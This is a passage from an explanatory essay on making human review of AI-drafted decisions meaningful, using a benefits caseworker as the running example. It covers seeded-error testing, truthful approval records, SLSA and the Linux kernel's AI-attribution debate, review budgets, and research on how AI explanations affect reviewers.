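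Like the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the 14% is an estimate of rd, and the seeds alone can't separate r from d. The staff might have reviewed 17.5% of the drafts and caught 80% of the mistakes in them, or reviewed every draft and caught only 14% because the screen hides the pay period.

A log of which payslips the staff opened can help narrow down why they missed seeds. If they opened the payslips for only nine of the 50 seeds and caught seven, the main problem is that they don't open the payslips. If they opened all 50 and caught seven, the cause could be the screen, their training or their attention.

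The estimate also applies only to the kinds of defect that the auditor planted. Litvak points out that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. If Dana's auditor plants 50 weekly payslips misread as monthly, the staff could do very well on the test and still miss every forged payslip.

### Why people miss rare defects

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first study of it, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

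Evans and colleagues tested whether experts have the same problem in their daily work. They inserted 100 cases, 50 of them with cancer, among the mammograms that radiologists read in the clinic. Even with these cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 known cancers. Nine months after the clinic part ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 inserted cases in one laboratory session, knowing that they were in a study. Half of the cases now showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

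The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists were, if anything, likely to have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

Searchers may give up sooner when they expect to find nothing, or they may demand clearer evidence before they report something. Dewis and colleagues offer a third explanation, mind wandering, which accounted for most of the effect in most of their analyses. All three would be familiar to a caseworker reviewing the eightieth correct draft of the day.

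An auditor who uses the formula therefore can't take d from a training exercise full of mistakes. Suppose 1% of items are defective and reviewers look at all of them. With the laboratory's catch rate of 88%, about 0.12% of approved items would be defective. With the clinic's 70%, it would be 0.30%, two and a half times as many. Better software can also lower d by making mistakes rarer.

Seeds should therefore be sparse, because too many would change the performance they are meant to measure. Fifty seeds among 10,000 drafts would raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 2.5%, which probably matters little. Becker and colleagues added far more when they had students search for rare Ts and Os, mixing in extra displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, most of the extra targets were the same letter, and students' success in finding that letter on the ordinary displays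 rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their success with the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. A heavily seeded test would thus overstate how well people normally find defects, mainly those that resemble the seeds.

An office might welcome that improvement and keep seeding to get it, but seeding can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe added so many extra targets that 44% of the images contained one. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the simulated tumours but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with tumours from those without. In Dana's office, a false alarm means that a tenant with a correct award waits longer for the rent money.

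### When reviewers recognise the test

Seeds measure ordinary work only if people can't tell them from ordinary items. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images of luggage with projected weapons. The screeners found 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse.

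The airport's screeners normally detected 88% of projected weapons. If they had recognised every unrealistic image as a test and caught it, their detection rate on the rest would have been about 82%. This is close to a worst case, because the raters were looking for specific flaws, and they judged only 14% of the images artificial in general. So the tests were probably useful, but the score was perhaps a few points too high.

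People can give a test away too. The US airport security agency, the TSA, also runs covert tests in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through a checkpoint. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat, at 40 airports, tests that local staff had been running. Officials told GAO that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and they suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports the auditors contacted, staff had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. Someone from outside Dana's office should therefore choose and place the seeds.

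Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A poor result is therefore more trustworthy than a good one. If Dana's colleagues catch 14% when they know seeds are present, they probably catch no more when they think there are none.

A testing programme can also deteriorate, just as the reviews it measures can. Nearly 14% of US airports reported no results from projected images for all of fiscal year 2013. Projection was switched off on some new machines because of a software problem, and staff had to send results from older machines by hand. The agency had no process for identifying airports that had not reported. It issued new procedures in October 2016, after GAO recommended that it collect complete results.

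### What monitoring does to the staff

Measuring people changes what they think their employer wants. Cigna shared its monthly counts with more than 70 of its doctors, who could compare themselves with their colleagues. Three former medical directors told ProPublica the message was that Cigna valued speed. These counts can help an auditor show that a doctor had too little time to review a claim, but sharing them can also lead doctors to spend even less time on each one.

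Tests can also make people anxious. The US airport agency changed its annual skills tests after screeners complained that parts of them caused unnecessary anxiety and hurt their performance. By contrast, screeners in research that Becker and colleagues cite said that projected images of weapons made their work more engaging, perhaps because the images gave them something to find.

A US airport screener who fails a covert test must stop that task until retrained, and one who misses too many projected images in a month must also retrain. Airports can project many images for each screener, but an office with 50 seeds has too few to judge individuals this way. In the mammogram study, each radiologist saw about eight of the 100 inserted cases, and only half of those showed cancer, so Evans and colleagues treated the whole practice as one reader. If a manager disciplined every caseworker who missed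 at least two seeds out of four, a careful caseworker who catches 80% of mistakes would have an 18% chance of being disciplined.

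## What a truthful approval record contains

Auditors have to re-review letters and plant errors partly because approval systems discard facts they could have kept with almost no effort. When Dana pressed "approve", her office's software could have stored whether the payslip was open and whether she was approving one letter or 50, but it stored neither. A fuller record could have kept her approval from implying that she had read the payslip, though it would not have made her read it.

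### Eight fields

Say the office redesigns its record. For a letter that Dana checks properly, it might look like this.

| Field | Entry for one letter | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "I compared the income in this letter with the payslip" | "Approved" means that the whole award is right |
| Version | Fingerprints of the letter and the payslip | The approval covers a letter that someone edited later |
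| Shown | Draft letter; payslip, page 1 of 2 | Dana saw everything in the tenant's file |
| Opened | Payslip, 09:14 to 09:17 | Dana used whatever was available to her |
| Decided by | Dana, acting on this letter alone | A person decided, when it was software using her account |
| Rule | One caseworker may approve awards under £800 (March version) | A stricter or later policy applied |
| Not checked | Whether the payslip is genuine; any second job | Somebody checked whatever the record leaves out |
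| Lapses | When the tenant reports a new income, or after 12 months | The approval still holds after the facts have changed |

The claim in an approval record should be specific enough that someone could find out if it is false. "I have reviewed this decision" could mean anything from a glance to an hour's work, but an auditor can test a claim that the reviewer compared two numbers. Nurses and managers at one English hospital trust disagreed about what a second signature covered. A field that required a specific claim would have had to name the bag, the pump or both.

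"Shown" and "opened" are easy to confuse. If Dana approves 50 letters from a list, the software has shown her 50 lines of text, but she hasn't opened any of the letters. The office also needs to keep a copy of what was on the screen, or a way to reproduce it. If a software update moves the pay period to a second tab, an auditor who logs in a year later will see a different page from the one Dana used.

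Nobody could list everything Dana didn't check, so that field should cover only the checks a reader would probably expect. Similarly, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires AI tools that look for bugs to state explicitly when they could not reproduce a bug, or could not build or test their fix, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

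Software can fill in most of the eight fields, but only Dana can supply the claim, and she may need to add to the list of things not checked. Every field should be recorded when the decision is made. The Army officers who invented counselling dates were able to because they filled in the form afterwards.

### Five labels

Each item also needs a label for the kind of approval it received, because most readers won't study eight fields.

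| Label | What happened | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item human review | A named person examined this item and could have refused it | A person stands behind the claim for this item |
| Review of a sample | People examined some items from the same batch | The batch has an estimated error rate |
| Standing approval | The item met a rule that a person had approved earlier | Somebody accepted this kind of item in advance |
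| Automated check | A named program tested the item | The item passed those tests |
| No review | The item went through unexamined | Nothing about its quality |

Sampling is the label most likely to mislead. If caseworkers check 50 letters out of 1,000 and correctly find no mistakes, the office can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5.8% of the batch contain mistakes. That may be good enough, but nobody has opened the other 950 letters, so each letter's record should show whether it was one of the 50.

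An item can have several labels, and the record should keep them all instead of merging them into "approved". A letter that passed an automated check and met a standing rule has two labels, and neither means that a person read the letter.

### Why "not reviewed" has to be a permitted answer

If Dana reviews a quarter of her letters and signs them all as reviewed, only 25% of her statements are true. A "no review" option raises that share even if she doesn't always use it. Suppose she marks a share h of her unreviewed letters honestly and goes on calling the rest reviewed. The share of "reviewed" labels that are true is then

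r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − h))

where r is her review rate. With r at 25% and h at 80%, she labels 600 of every 1,000 letters "no review" and 400 "reviewed", and 250 of those 400 labels (62.5%) are true. If h rises to 95%, the figure is 87%. She hasn't read a single extra payslip, but her word is worth far more. The 600 admissions also tell an auditor that she reviewed at most 40% of the letters, which the old log could never have revealed.

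All of this depends on h, and h depends on what happens to people who use the "no review" label. If "no review" entries bring reprimands, Dana will stop making them, and the label "reviewed" will again be true only a quarter of the time. Army officers faced a similar choice about whether to report missed training. An office that gives each caseworker 90 drafts a day and receives no "no review" entries should suspect that some of its "reviewed" labels are false.

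Some items can't be released if they are honestly labelled "no review". If a state requires a doctor to review each denial, for example, a health insurer can't send out a denial with that label, so its doctors would still be under pressure to say they reviewed it. The label helps most where an organisation may lawfully let an item through unread and is willing to admit it.

### A database change at ten past two

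A theatre uses an AI agent to tidy its customer database. After a complaint about missing tickets, an auditor finds this line in the log:

*14 September 2026, 02:10. Merge customer accounts. Approved by J. Smith.*

Smith was asleep when the change was allowed, but the approval record reads as though Smith reviewed and allowed it in the middle of the night. In June, Smith had approved a rule that let the agent merge duplicate accounts overnight, and the permission software put the rule owner's name on everything the rule allowed. A truthful entry would be longer because it would include these facts.

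| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Labels | Standing approval; automated check |
| Claim | This change met the conditions of rule 12 |
| Decided by | Permission software, with no person involved on the night |
| Rule | Rule 12, version 3: merge accounts with the same name and address, up to 500 a night, after a successful backup. J. Smith approved this version on 3 June 2026 |
| Version | Fingerprint of the script; 412 accounts affected; backup of 01:55 |
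| Shown | To J. Smith on 3 June: the text of the rule and ten sample pairs. On 14 September: nothing to anyone |
| Opened | Two of the ten sample pairs, on 3 June |
| Not checked | Whether the accounts merged on 14 September belonged to the same people |
| Lapses | Rule 12 ends on 3 December 2026, or when J. Smith changes jobs |

With the new entry, the auditor can examine the rule instead of asking what Smith saw at 02:10. A father and son with the same name and address would meet the rule's conditions, which might explain the missing tickets. The entry is also fairer to Smith, who is responsible for a rule that was too loose but not for a decision about 412 accounts Smith never saw.

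### Tying an approval to one version

The "version" field relies on a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the approval contains the letter's hash, the payments software can recompute the hash before releasing any money and refuse to pay if it doesn't match the one in the approval.

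A hash covers only the content it was computed from. The theatre's script had the same hash on 13 September, when it merged nine accounts, as on 14 September, when it merged 412, because only the data had changed. The rewritten entry therefore includes the number of accounts and the backup. A hash of a command such as `python3 setup.py` has the same weakness, since it stays the same even if someone edits `setup.py`.

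Code-hosting services can automatically cancel an approval when the code changes, but, as at Manji's company, the renewed approval doesn't show whether anyone looked at the change. The record could store the difference between the old and new versions, with an entry such as "renewed; no lines changed". A reader could then tell a renewal that covered no changes from one that covered 200 new lines.

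An approval can go out of date without an edit. Dana's does when the tenant gets a pay rise, even though the letter and payslip are unchanged. A standing approval needs an end date for the same reason, and perhaps a limit on how often the agent may use it.

### The in-toto format and SLSA's two-party review

Programmers have standard formats for some of these fields. In-toto is an open framework for signed claims about how people and tools made a piece of software. Its attestations have three layers, as Xygeni's *Attestation format* explains. The outer envelope carries the signature and contains a statement. The statement identifies what the claim is about and contains the predicate, which holds the details.

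In-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires the middle layer of an attestation to list each subject with a name and a hash, and to identify the type of claim by a web address. For the theatre's change, the subject would be the script, the type might be "standing approval", and the predicate would hold the remaining fields. Software that accepts only the type "human review" would reject this attestation even if its signature were valid. But the signer chooses the type, so someone who reviewed nothing can still issue an attestation of human review.

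SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for judging how far to trust software. Its *Source* part covers how code changes and has four levels in the current version, 1.2. At level 2, the system that hosts the code must record each change when it happens, including who made it and what controls applied. Level 4 adds two-party review, which requires two trusted people to agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers.

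Several of the details match the fields above:

- The approval has to cover the final version, so reviewers must also review any edits made along the way.
- It applies to one place. Copying reviewed code to another project generally requires a new review.
- The system must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do.
- The organisation must document what its controls mean, and if it switches one off, its claim to have used that control continuously starts again from a later version.

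SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. An AI agent that uploads a change under its own account therefore can't count as one of the two trusted persons required, and the change needs two human reviewers. However, an organisation may give a "trusted robot" a perpetual exception, for instance to merge routine updates. Code at the highest SLSA level can therefore include changes that no person reviewed, and a customer who sees only the level won't know which ones.

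SLSA's two-person review rule exists mainly to stop one person from slipping something harmful into the code. It makes that harder even when the second reviewer is hurried, because the person can't be sure the reviewer will approve the change without checking it. The rule is less useful against honest mistakes. SLSA recommends, but does not require, that reviews cover at least the security of the code, and it sets no standard for how closely reviewers read.

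| Mechanism | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This is exactly the content that has the approval | Whether the signer read it |
| Automatic cancellation | Somebody approved again after the last change | Whether they looked at the change |
| In-toto attestation | The holder of a key made this type of claim about this content | Whether the claim is true |
| SLSA two-party review | Two authorised accounts agreed to the final version, unless an exception applied | Whether either person examined it, or an AI was using the account |

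These mechanisms narrow down what the signer claimed and which content the claim covers, which makes a false claim easier to expose, but they cannot prove that anyone paid attention.

### The Linux kernel's tags

Linux kernel developers spent much of 2026 arguing in public about what a record of AI-assisted work should contain. Every patch, or proposed change, needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation forbids AI agents to add this line because "only humans can legally certify" the certificate. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

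A sign-off is a claim about where code came from, not a claim that anyone read it. The separate rule about AI requires review. Any program can type the sign-off line, so the rule works only if people set up their agents to obey it. When they do, a human must answer for every patch.

The Linux kernel's policy on AI-assisted code came out of the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior kernel developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin promised there to document the rules but did not commit to enforcing them. The kernel documentation for version 7.0 asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`.

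On 2 July 2026 Jeff Layton, a kernel developer, proposed dropping the tag (quoted in full in a mailing list reply, Pinchart 2026). He argued that not everyone used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, objected that he needed to know when a patch involved AI so that he could review it accordingly. Layton (2026) asked whether Kroah-Hartman would then review the patch more carefully, ignore it, or compile statistics.

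That was the right question, because the tag told a reviewer rather little. Another message asked how much help should count, and contrasted a patch that an AI wrote in one go with one that a person carefully reviewed afterwards, though both could carry the same tag. A later exchange made the related point that what matters is what the AI did, and asked whether the project would also have to tag its AI code reviewer, Sashiko.

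As a compromise, Corbet (2026) circulated Christian Brauner's shorter version of the tag, `Assisted-by: LLM`, on 22 July in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. It leaves out the name of the large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind these coding tools. Corbet hesitated to adopt it without a consensus, and said at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing the AI's tasks, such as design, code or tests, which would have been more useful to a reviewer than a product name.

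The Maintainers Summit agreed on 8 October to drop the tag requirement, and Levin posted a patch to remove it the next day, as Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports. Kroah-Hartman had come to support the change, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The project had not yet merged the patch on 16 October. The kernel's page on AI assistants no longer has a section on the tag, but the ban on AI sign-offs remains.

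Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the development cycle then under way, about 10%, carried the tag. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash, so a missing tag doesn't show that the author used no AI. Linux Stans also reports a guess by one maintainer, Dave Airlie, that around 90% of contributors use AI tools. Nobody knows what share of changes involved AI, but if it were half, about 44% of the 16,649 untagged changes would have involved it too. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and another maintainer thought it would be handy. Unlike a missing tag, it would be an explicit claim that could be shown to be false. Proving it false would still be difficult because, as a developer in the July discussion observed, people can deny using AI and there is no definite proof.

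The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to disclose when a tool produced a meaningful part of their contribution, and the summit suggested doing so in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. A sentence or two there can tell the reviewer what the AI did, but it is less useful to someone investigating a bug years later because the cover letter doesn't become part of the code's permanent change log. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, complains that nobody will readily be able to determine whether AI-written code introduced a defect. The mailing list's archive may preserve the answer, but someone would have to search for it.

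### What detailed records cost

Longer records take time that could have gone into the review. With 90 drafts a day, Dana has about four minutes and 40 seconds for each. If she had to fill in eight fields herself at five seconds apiece, she would lose an hour a day and have four minutes left for each draft. Software should fill in whatever it can observe, and readers should see the label first, with the other fields a click away. The kernel's experience also suggests dropping any field for which nobody can name a use.

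Privacy is a harder problem, because a log of what Dana opened, and for how long, also shows how she spends her day, and her manager may be tempted to rank staff by it. The office could limit access to auditors and delete the timings after the next audit. Keeping what the screen showed would mean storing more copies of tenants' payslips. Storing a hash avoids the extra copy if the office already keeps the original, but anyone who sees the hash of a single wage could recover the figure by hashing every plausible wage until one matched. An approval record could also reveal company secrets. In the kernel discussion, Theodore Ts'o opposed requiring the model's name because some developers might be using unannounced products (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

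Detailed fields can also become a formality, like the signature they were meant to support. If the form opens with "Not checked: nothing" already filled in, most people will leave it, and the record will contain a more specific falsehood than a signature alone would. DeepDelver's company did much the same when it accepted ready-made board minutes. Ryabitsev found it "pretty easy" to teach an AI agent to add its own notes on how it had helped. That saves typing, but the entry is then the agent's account of its own work.

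A safer form defaults to "no review" and requires the signer to take an action to claim more. Staff shouldn't be able to edit the fields the software fills in, since these can expose a false claim. If Dana records that she compared the letter with the payslip but the "opened" field is empty, the software can prompt her to explain before the letter goes out.

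## Keeping real review behind the signature

To review a payslip properly, Dana needs enough time, useful information, the authority to refuse and some reason to use that authority. A prompt about an empty "opened" field can make a false claim awkward, but it doesn't give her time to read the payslip. If she has 90 drafts, a screen that hides the pay period and a manager who questions every refusal, a better form will mostly produce more detailed records of payslips she approved without reading.

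### A budget for review time

A review budget is a limit on how many items staff may sign as reviewed. It comes from the hours they have:

items that staff can review = staff hours × 60 / minutes per item

Suppose the office has six caseworkers who each have seven hours a day for reviews, and a full review takes 12 minutes. Together they have 2,520 minutes, enough for 210 drafts. The software sends them 540 a day, so they can fully review at most 39%, however conscientious they are.

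Over a five-day week, that is 1,050 reviews for 2,700 drafts. If 2% of the drafts are wrong and a review catches 80% of mistakes, the office has these choices:

| Choice | Mistakes caught | Wrong letters sent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire ten more caseworkers and review everything | 43 of 54 | 11 | Ten salaries |
| Process only what six people can review | 17 of 21 | 4 | 1,650 more tenants waiting each week |
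| Review 1,050 and label the rest "no review" | 17 of 54 | 37 | More wrong letters, openly unreviewed |

An office that sets no budget usually ends up giving each draft less time, here four minutes and 40 seconds. This can catch more mistakes than reviewing fewer drafts in full. Under the search formula that Lijo borrowed, with an average of five minutes to find a mistake, a reviewer finds 91% of mistakes in 12 minutes and 61% in four minutes and 40 seconds. Quick reviews of every draft would then catch 61% of all mistakes, while full reviews of 39% of the drafts would catch 35%. But if opening the case and finding the right page take up the first three minutes, quick reviews would catch 28% and full reviews 32%. To know which case applies, the office has to time its own reviews, preferably with reviewers who have shown that they can find planted errors.

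The budget also depends on what the signature claims. If checking only the income and the pay period takes four minutes, Dana can do that for all 90 drafts in six hours and truthfully sign a narrow claim. The rent and household size then belong under "not checked", unless somebody else checks them.

*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for it. Reviewers may be less careful late in the day than in the morning, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotating them and training them to recognise their own fatigue. It is a position paper about AI agents and doesn't measure how much either step helps.

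### Replacing the approval with an automated check

A second program could check the 1,650 drafts that nobody has time to review each week. It would read every payslip and flag any draft that seems to have the wrong income. The office would test the program by planting errors, then publish the share it catches, say 70%.

On 2,700 drafts, the program would flag about 38 of the 54 mistakes. If it also flagged 2% of the correct drafts, it would add 53 false alarms. Caseworkers would need about 18 of their 210 weekly hours to review all 91 flagged drafts. If they recognised the real mistakes, the office would stop more than twice as many wrong letters as before.

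A large part of an automated check's appeal is its published catch rate. If a draft "passed a check that catches 70% of misread incomes," a tenant or an auditor can judge how far to rely on the result, while Dana's signature comes with no such rate. A program also applies the same test to the five-hundredth draft as to the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

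The main objection is that the rate, like the result of any seeded test, holds only for the kinds of error that somebody planted. The program may also share weaknesses with the software that wrote the draft. If both read blurred scans badly, the program could catch 70% of planted errors but far fewer of the errors the drafting software makes. A new payslip format can also make the rate obsolete immediately. Finally, a company that sells such a check has an incentive to test it on easy errors.

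People can also notice things nobody thought to test for, such as a note in the file saying the tenant lost her job last week. And some laws require a person to make certain decisions, such as insurance denials in several US states.

An automated check is therefore a good replacement where the office can describe the defect precisely and plant realistic examples of it. This works for misread payslips but not for judging whether a tenant's circumstances justify an exception, because two experienced caseworkers might disagree about the right answer. The office could let the program check incomes, and caseworkers could spend the time saved on exceptions, flagged drafts and a random sample of the drafts that passed. The sample would show whether the 70% figure was still right.

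### Explanations that discourage checking

Dana's software could give reasons for each award in a short paragraph beside the draft. This seems helpful, since a reviewer who sees the reasoning should be able to find the flaw in it. Researchers from Harvard Business School and several other institutions tested that idea with 228 people screening entries to a real competition for health projects.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries should go through to the next round. They judged some entries alone and others with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the AI model GPT-4, either with or without a written rationale. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they had the rationale. For objective criteria, which people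 can check against the facts, the rationale made no significant difference.

The extra agreement did not improve the decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later version covering 3,002 decisions, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) found that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than without it, but no better with rationales than with bare recommendations. By September 2026, as quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the researchers had found that bare recommendations improved decisions and rationales did not.

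The most worrying figures concern good entries that GPT-4 wrongly recommended rejecting. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in the ESSEC Knowledge interview *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that people overrode the AI in 80% of these cases when they saw only its recommendation and in 40% when they also saw its rationale. A similar drop in Dana's office would halve the number of mistakes its reviews catch. However, Ayoubi doesn't say how many cases the percentages are based on, and a rejection counted as wrong if a panel of experts liked the entry, which is a looser standard than a payslip provides.

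Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern on questions with definite answers. They showed 320 people an AI's predictions and asked them to make their own, such as whether a student would pass a course. Adding a written explanation made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and left their accuracy about the same.

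Overall accuracy can hold steady while reviewers catch fewer of an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 70 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people follow it in 80% of the cases where it is right and overrule it in 40% of the cases where it is wrong, so they get 56 + 12 = 68 right. With explanations, those rates become 85% and 30%, and people get 59.5 + 9 = 68.5 right. Accuracy rises slightly, but people catch only 30% of the AI's mistakes instead of 40%. An office that adds a reviewer to catch mistakes should measure the share caught.

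The evidence doesn't support a ban on explanations. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which people recovered from 16.2% of an AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation, and from 37.5% when they saw the AI's estimate of its own reliability instead. The researchers revised their paper in August 2026. They reported that the differences between the four kinds of help they tested fell just short of statistical significance, and concluded that no single kind works best everywhere.

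An explanation seems most useful when checking it is easier than doing the whole task, as Helena Vasconcelos argues in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* A paragraph on how the software calculated the income takes Dana about as long to verify as the payslip, so she will be tempted to take it on trust. If the software instead draws a yellow box around the words "pay period: weekly", she can check them in two seconds.

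The box should also be on the payslip rather than in a separate panel. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. They still accepted about as much of the AI's advice as before, so the study isn't evidence that explanations led to worse decisions.

The order in which the screen shows information also matters. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that makes reviewers record their own judgement before it reveals the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, marks the differences and links each of the AI's conclusions to a passage in the document. Recording a judgement first is the independent check that the nurses in Westbrook's study rarely made. A full evaluation of every item would use up the budget quickly, so Dana's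 office might ask for an independent answer only on the income.

Questioning the AI is a poor substitute for looking at the document. In a study of 72 consultants reported by MIT Sloan, the model often responded to challenges with more forceful arguments for its answer, even when the answer was wrong.

### The authority to refuse

Dana may find a mistake and still be unable to stop the letter. Some systems release an item automatically if nobody objects within, say, 24 hours, so a caseworker who falls behind approves drafts by doing nothing. In others, a supervisor can release a draft the caseworker refused, under the caseworker's name. A draft should stay on hold until somebody acts, and a supervisor who overrules Dana should have to sign in their own name and give a reason. If the award turns out to be wrong, the record will show who decided to pay it.

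She also needs some power over the software. If she finds five misread payslips before ten o'clock, sending back five drafts won't help the tenants whose letters are in her colleagues' queues. When reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the whole system, the ICO suggests a fallback, such as returning to manual processing while the developers repair it. It also says reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior managers, which would have helped the junior nurses who were reluctant to contradict a senior colleague.

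Formal authority to stop the software may mean little if using it delays everyone's work. If an office can't manage a morning without the software, Dana will probably never stop it, so the office should plan and rehearse a fallback in advance.

### When refusing takes a form and approving takes a click

Suppose "approve" takes one click, while "send back" opens a form that takes six minutes. On a day when ten drafts look doubtful to Dana, sending them all back takes her an hour, enough time for five full reviews. If only two of the ten prove to be wrong, her manager sees low output and eight needless refusals. Dana will soon start approving drafts she doubts. She also has a reason not to open the payslip, because if she finds a mistake, she has to fill in the form.

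The office could make approving a draft and sending it back take the same amount of time. Before the draft appears, Dana types in the amount and the pay period from the payslip, and the software compares her entry with its own. If they match, she can approve. If they don't, the draft goes back automatically, with her entry as the explanation. She never has to decide whether a doubt justifies six minutes of work. At 20 seconds a draft, typing would take half an hour a day, which has to come out of the time budgeted for review.

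This works for facts that Dana can copy from a document. Where refusal depends on judgement, it may be enough for Dana to choose from a short list of reasons and for a colleague to write up the details. The office shouldn't drop reasons altogether, because developers need them to fix the software, and the ICO expects organisations to log each override of an AI decision with the reasons for it.

Written reasons for an approval are weak evidence that the approver thought independently. In a trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, 50 professional analysts worked through a data analysis with an AI agent. At each of several decisions with two defensible options, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time on the analytical decisions. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated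 the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Going along with the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible, but an auditor reading those justifications would have found sensible reasons in the analysts' own names and little sign that a coin flip had determined the choice.

Paying people to find mistakes becomes more expensive as the drafts improve. If the 12 minutes Dana spends reviewing a draft are worth £3, a bonus for each mistake caught would have to be at least £3 / (p × d) to make the effort worthwhile, where p is the share of drafts that are wrong and d is the chance that a review catches the mistake. If 2% of drafts are wrong and reviews catch 80% of mistakes, that is £187.50. If only 0.2% are wrong, it is £1,875. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research that reaches the same general conclusion, and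 adds that an organisation might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

Seeded errors can achieve some of that without harming any tenants. One seeded error for every 200 drafts would raise the share of drafts containing an error from 0.2% to about 0.7% and cut the necessary bonus to around £536. That is still a large sum, and a bonus for catches also encourages false alarms. It is probably more sensible to pay for the time a review takes than for each catch, and to use seeded errors to check whether the team as a whole is finding errors.

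### Signing first and telling the truth

A less expensive approach is to try to make people more honest through the act of signing itself. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues published *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, which claimed that people lie less on a form if they sign a promise of honesty at the top, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. The paper reported two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurer. In the field experiment, customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, although a higher figure could raise their premiums. Several government agencies adopted the idea because moving a signature line costs almost nothing.

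Eight years later the same researchers, with two new colleagues, reported in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) that they could not reproduce the result. Signing first made no difference in five experiments on variations of the idea, with 4,559 people in total, or in a close repetition of an original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people.

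They also released the insurance data. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated it. For example, the distances were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, whereas fewer real drivers cover 40,000 miles than 10,000. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023 the blog also reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments.

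The failed replications tested where the signature goes, so they don't prove that signing never affects honesty, but they remove the best-known reason to expect much from it. The experiments also studied people who knew the truth about themselves and might misreport it. If Dana sincerely counts a glance at the list as a review, a solemn promise at the top of the screen wouldn't help. Having her sign a specific claim might help, because she can't easily persuade herself that she compared two numbers when she saw only one.

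### Who takes the blame

When a letter turns out to be wrong, the record identifies the person who signed it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

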